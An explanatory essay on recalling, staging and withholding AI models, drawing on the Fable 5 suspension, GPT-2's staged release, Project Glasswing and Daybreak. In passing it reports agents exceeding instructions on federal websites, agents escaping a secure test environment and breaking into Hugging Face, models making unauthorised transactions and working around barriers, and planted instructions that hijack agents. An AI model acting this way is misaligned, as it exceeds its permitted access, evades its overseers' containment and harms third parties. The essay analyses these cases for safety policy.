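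The order restricted only some users, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone. With a way to verify users, it could have restricted access much more narrowly.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over one narrow weakness. It had said at launch that no safeguard could stop every attempt to bypass it, and it argued that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic also found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little risk. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that risk, but it says the government's letter contained no details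 to support a different conclusion.

Anthropic disabled the models on the day of the order but took almost three weeks to bring Fable 5 back. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Within days, some users complained that the model was performing worse, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

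### What a recall can't undo

A recall prevents only future harm. Suppose an update to the email agent raises its incidents from 100 to 1,000 a day, and the developer takes five days to remove it, about as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o. The update would cause 4,500 extra incidents, and removing it wouldn't retrieve any of the misdirected messages. Some software does damage much faster. O'Brien and colleagues cite a fault in trading software that cost Knight Capital, an American financial firm, $440 million in under an hour in 2012. For an agent that makes payments, an automatic limit has to stop the losses before anyone can organise a recall.

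Stopping an agent abruptly can cause problems too. If it has paid 60 of a company's 200 invoices, somebody has to find out which 60 before another agent or a person takes over.

A model is also harder to withdraw once customers depend on it. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Neither had time to become essential to other products. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to act as customers build more on their models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, but Gartner advised affected businesses to pause work that couldn't tolerate a weaker substitute. It told them to rank the processes that used the model by importance, autonomy and how easily they could reverse mistakes. Individual users can also become attached to a model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o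 with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

A rollback also brings back the older version's faults. If OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would regain more informative reasoning to monitor, but Sol made more unauthorised transactions than Astra and tried harder to get around barriers. Anthropic had a similar problem when it passed suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack.

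Sometimes no version of an agent is good enough. Marcus (2026) argues in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that developers should withdraw all such agents until they can fix them, as carmakers recall cars with defective brakes. His reason is that Anthropic has now had the same kind of incidents as OpenAI. He is right that switching between versions or companies doesn't help if they all share the fault. But developers could address much of the danger by disabling the agents' internet access, which would still let people use them to draft documents or work on files.

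### Faults that nobody notices

Companies can act quickly on a fault that users see and dislike. Meta removed an Instagram AI feature in July 2026 after complaints about privacy (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*). *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes other features that companies pulled within days of launch.

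Less visible faults can take much longer to discover. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI disclosed in late September that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agents don't appear to have disclosed anything secret, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

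A large rise in failures can be hard to detect if few people report them. Suppose a fault raises the email agent's incidents from 100 to 150 a day, and users report one incident in a hundred. Over 16 days, the developer would get about 24 reports instead of the usual 16, which already varies by about 4 by chance. The fault would have caused 800 extra incidents by then, and the increase in reports would barely be noticeable.

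### Open weights

A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights openly. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. Anyone who has downloaded the files can keep running the faulty version, remove its safeguards or build it into another product, and the developer may not know who they are. As Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out, OpenAI couldn't have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open model. A developer also loses control of a closed model if somebody steals its weights.

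The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to drop the old one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could help find and shut down harmful deployments, since most large ones run on their machines. This might work fairly well for an ordinary fault, because few businesses want an agent that emails the wrong people. It would work badly for a model that helps criminals, who would want to keep the faulty version.

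Open weights protect users from a mistaken recall. A business running its own copy of an open model could have kept working even if the model's developer had received an order like the one Anthropic received. But before release, the developer of an open model has to judge the remaining risk as if the faulty version will stay in use indefinitely.

### What a working recall would require

A developer that launches with a known weakness knows what to watch for, so it can set triggers for a response in advance. For the email agent, sending could turn off automatically after more than 150 confirmed incidents in a day. If a single message exposes a patient's records, a named person could be required to decide within an hour whether to turn off sending.

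Anthropic says governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A score would be more useful if it came with a required response and a deadline. Anthropic has promised immediate countermeasures only for the most severe jailbreaks.

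Developers can't rely on complaints alone to detect incidents. The developer of the email agent could check a random sample of 10,000 finished tasks a day, but at the agent's usual error rate, this would find only one incident every ten days. The developer would also need to check the riskiest messages more often, such as those to new recipients. To limit the harm from false alarms, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

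The developer also needs a fallback that it has tested under real conditions, for example by moving 1% of customers to it for a day. O'Brien and colleagues want customers in safety-critical work to have their own backups, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. They also recommend exceptions to any guarantee of continuous service, because an unconditional guarantee could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon.

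O'Brien and colleagues say the developer should notify safety-critical customers first. A useful notice about an email agent would list the messages it sent while it was faulty, so that users could check them. The developer would also have to contact outsiders whose data the agent had exposed. Users also need to be told about restrictions, because otherwise they can't tell a restricted answer from the model's best effort. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a policy of secretly limiting the model's use for AI research after critics accused it of "secret sabotage". After the June withdrawal, Anthropic said it would tell users whenever it blocked a request to Fable 5 and passed it to Opus 4.8.

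Finally, a recall plan should oblige someone to act. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team on duty shuts it down because the response plan allows it. Permission may not be enough, since a recall costs money and can send customers to a less careful competitor. The plan should require the person on duty to act when the trigger is met, and require any executive who overrules that person to record the reasons. Companies need to write this rule themselves because many agents will fall outside the EU's future duty to withdraw faulty high-risk systems.

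The plan also has to say who can end the recall and what evidence they need. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing of the repair, ideally with outside testers. OpenAI's repairs to its test systems after the Hugging Face attack weren't enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents got out of a supposedly secure environment again in September, and OpenAI had to stop training a second time.

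## Is it better to release in stages or to withhold?

A recall starts only after a fault has done some harm, but a developer can limit that harm by starting with fewer users. In a staged release, the developer expands access or capabilities in steps and decides at each step whether to continue. Withholding means keeping a model or capability from the public, temporarily or permanently. The two often overlap, because a developer can withhold a model from the public while giving it to selected organisations. Both can provide extra time, which helps only if someone uses it.

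### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It published a much smaller version instead, then three larger ones over nine months. The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and how credible people found its writing in surveys by Cornell University researchers.

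| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI used the time to study misuse with four research organisations. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but decided it wasn't accurate enough to use alone. If 1 article in 100 were machine-written and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged articles.

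The limits did delay the public release of a full-size model for a while. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. Some other developers also held back their large models. By November, others had published larger models, and OpenAI released the full model, mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

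That finding is hard to interpret because the delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to interest propagandists. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more coherent. It also justified the last stage partly by the small gain in credibility over the August version, but that gain was 0.19 points, while the gain over the May version was 0.84. Comparing each stage only with the one before can hide a growing risk, just as a moving baseline does for marginal risk.

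KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses some critics' accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

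OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the staged release of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had worked on the release, objected that it was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current practice of learning from each deployment. Brundage is right about the method, since OpenAI released the model in increments and published what it learned at each one. The release was probably more valuable as an example of this method than as protection against harm.

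### More options than open or closed

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) ranks release methods by openness in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, available to other software through the cloud, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make a model easier for outsiders to study but harder for the developer to control.

Staged release describes a schedule, whereas the other five options describe a kind of access. A developer can start with hosted access and end with downloads, as Stability AI planned to do with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Someone leaked the model's weights 12 days after the hosted release began, before the company had planned to offer downloads. A staged release therefore also depends on the developer's security.

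Solaiman estimates that serious research into a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A release stage of a few days can reveal that an agent deletes files, but it is too short to show whether a hiring agent treats applicants unfairly.

Closed access lets whoever controls it decide who benefits, which concentrates power in a few rich companies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets a model early. This would widen the range of uses, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access for reporting unflattering findings. Developers still mostly decide who gets early access.

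### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a more serious version of the GPT-2 problem in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their software before criminals got a similar model.

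The partners used the time well in some places. According to a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and they had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised the lack of patches and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic had fair reason to withhold the details, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers and the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed. But the slow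 repairs show that a head start has to last long enough for people to fix the flaws they find.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the whole change had taken less than three months.

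Anthropic had some evidence for the change. Fable 5 sent requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and hadn't found one. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, though, and some security experts doubted the safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. The final tests may have finished that week. But neither Glasswing announcement had specified what result the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether they met an existing standard or the standard changed.

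The restriction delayed public access to a model of this class by nine weeks. Mythos 5, the version without hacking safeguards, remained limited to approved organisations for longer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has similar abilities, after only three months. In October, Anthropic replaced its single group of partners with three tiers of access for security professionals, so the restriction on the strongest hacking abilities has become lasting.

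### Daybreak

OpenAI restricts hacking abilities in much the same way. Its Daybreak programme, which began in May 2026, gives approved organisations access without many of the filters that block security work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. The Stack reports that Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with adjusted safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, which members may use to test attacks on systems they have permission to attack.

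Daybreak's member organisations got Astra a few days before paying customers did. OpenAI planned to extend access to the most advanced hacking functions from its first testers to Daybreak Blue. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes another part of the programme, Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

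A head start of a few days does little for defenders. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, not counting the time users need to install the patch. The continuing limit on the strongest functions matters more than the head start. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, calls the period before powerful hacking tools become widespread the "defenders window" in *The AI policy window is open*. Daybreak extends that window only while other developers also restrict such tools.

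Vetting users reduces misuse, because a hospital's security team is much less likely than a stranger to attack anyone. But it does little about faults in the agent itself. An agent that emails the wrong person once in 100,000 tasks will do so for approved customers too.

### What a small rollout can reveal

For faults like that one, the main argument for releasing in stages is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. After giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It learned a similar lesson in 2026 from the long-running model it had to withdraw from its own employees. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that improving this model on tests built from those failures also made it behave more safely in real use.

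The hypothetical email agent shows how much a small stage can reveal. At full scale it handles 10 million tasks a day, so a 1% rollout gives 100,000. If a fault occurs in 1 task in 100,000, the chance that it appears at least once on the first day is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Within three days, the chance of at least one incident is 95%. The developer should expect about three incidents by then, compared with 300 if it had launched to everyone.

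This fault alone doesn't justify the delay. Avoiding 297 incidents at $200 each saves about $59,000, while making 99% of users wait three days costs them up to $30 million in lost time, or less if they can use an older agent meanwhile. The small rollout is meant to limit the harm if the release also has a much worse fault that the developer doesn't know about yet.

The developer also has to learn that the fault has occurred. If it relies on users, who report one incident in a hundred, it will need 300 days instead of three for a 95% chance of hearing about the fault. A second model could check every task in the 1% rollout for about $500 a day, at half a cent per task. If that model catches 60% of incidents, the developer needs five days for the same chance.

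A stage must also last longer if the fault is rarer. The table shows how long each stage must last for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once.

| Frequency of the fault | 1% rollout | 10% rollout | Full launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million tasks | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion tasks | 82 years | 8 years | 300 days |

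A developer who spends a week at 1% and a week at 10% will therefore find the first fault early, but has only about a 54% chance of seeing the second before the full launch, when that fault starts to happen about once a day. These times also assume that the first users resemble the rest. A developer who starts with office workers won't see a fault that only affects hospital rotas, however long they wait. Choosing the 1% at random avoids this problem, but puts the agent in some dangerous settings from the first day.

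### When a quiet rollout is misleading

The calculation fails for faults that attackers trigger, because attackers choose when to act. Suppose a criminal needs $5,000 worth of work to plant instructions that reach one user in ten and hijack 1% of the agents they reach, earning $50 per hijacked agent. During the 1% rollout, the agent has 10,000 users, so the attack would hijack 10 agents and earn $500. After the full launch to a million users, it would hijack 1,000 and earn $50,000. A sensible criminal would therefore wait, and the developer would see no attacks until the full launch, however long the small rollout lasted.

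A developer can partly correct for this by paying people to attack the model early. A reward of $10,000 for each working attack would make the effort worthwhile even if the product had only 10,000 users. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and learned more than it would have from a month of ordinary customer use with no reported attacks.

Staged release also fails when the first occurrence is a disaster. If the fault that appears in 1 task in 100,000 exposes a hospital group's entire archive, discovering it means exposing the archive, and there is a 63% chance of that on the first day. If the fault is rarer, the small rollout will probably miss it. Thirty days without a failure at 1% amount to 3 million tasks, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in a million. At full scale, that rate could mean ten disasters a day.

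### The case for withholding

A staged release is an experiment on people, many of whom never agreed to it. Even if the email agent's first 10,000 users volunteer, the people they write to have no chance to consent. In the three-day example, about one of the three expected incidents would harm someone who doesn't use the agent. The developer could avoid most of this harm by limiting the agent to drafting messages in the first stage, but would then learn little about how the agent sends them.

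The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligent AI has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. OpenAI argues in effect that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt.

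OpenAI and MIRI disagree about whether smaller failures of the same kind will come before a catastrophe, while people can still learn from them. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for OpenAI's view, because it was a limited incident that led to stricter safeguards. But it still harmed Hugging Face, and the next incident may be worse. MIRI's argument is strongest for abilities that could do irreparable harm the first time, and barely applies to failures like misdirected emails.

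Another objection is that developers tend to move to the next stage by default. Once they have announced a schedule, customers expect the next stage, and a lack of bad news can look like a reason to proceed. In August 2019, OpenAI said that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plan for GPT-2. Neither changed the plan, and OpenAI released the full model even though its partners had shown that extremists could adapt it.

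OpenAI has stopped other models before any customer had them. It temporarily withdrew the long-running model from employees, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after customers had it, but only because the government ordered it to. Stopping is probably easier before the first public stage than between later ones, so the decision to begin a staged release deserves almost as much scrutiny as the decision to complete it.

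### Three replies to withholding

Developers often argue against withholding a model on the grounds that rivals will release something similar anyway. The cases of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview partly support this argument, since other developers caught up within months. But a delay of months is still useful if people use it to repair software. The argument also holds only if the rivals' products are at least as dangerous, and for ordinary faults they may be safer. The new email agent would cause 100 incidents a day, while its best rival causes 50 for the same work. If customers would otherwise use the rival, withholding the new agent prevents 50 incidents a day.

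Withholding also denies people benefits. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, yet at launch the public version passed most biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic planned to give selected researchers access without those safeguards. Such programmes recover some of the benefit, but mostly for institutions that a company already knows and trusts, so a small laboratory in a poor country may wait much longer.

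Finally, a withheld model may still be running, because developers use their unreleased models for research. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so keeping it from the public did not protect Hugging Face. Without a check before wide internal use, like the one OpenAI introduced for Astra, withholding a model removes the risk of misuse by customers but not the risk from the model's own actions. The public also loses the model's benefits.

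### Conditions for each

Releasing in stages is better when a fault is fairly common, easy to detect and possible to repair. The email agent meets these conditions if the developer checks every task in the first stage and can switch off sending at once. Three days at 1% would also provide the 300,000 real tasks the developer needed for a clean test of a limit of 1 in 100,000. The developer should decide beforehand what result would stop the rollout, and require a named person to approve each new stage, so that the rollout halts if nobody decides.

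Withholding a model is better than releasing it in stages when the first failure could be a disaster, when attackers have good reason to wait for the full launch and paid testers keep finding attacks that work, or when the developer plans to publish the weights, since it can't take them back. In each case, the developer also needs to restrict its own use of the model and say what evidence would end the restriction.

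When a model is dangerous because it is good at finding software flaws, it is usually best to withhold that ability from the public and give it to defenders. How long the restriction lasts should depend on how quickly the flaws are fixed. For example, Anthropic could have said in April that it would keep the restriction until maintainers had fixed 80% of the serious flaws it had reported. According to the last count it published before releasing Fable 5, maintainers had fixed 14%.
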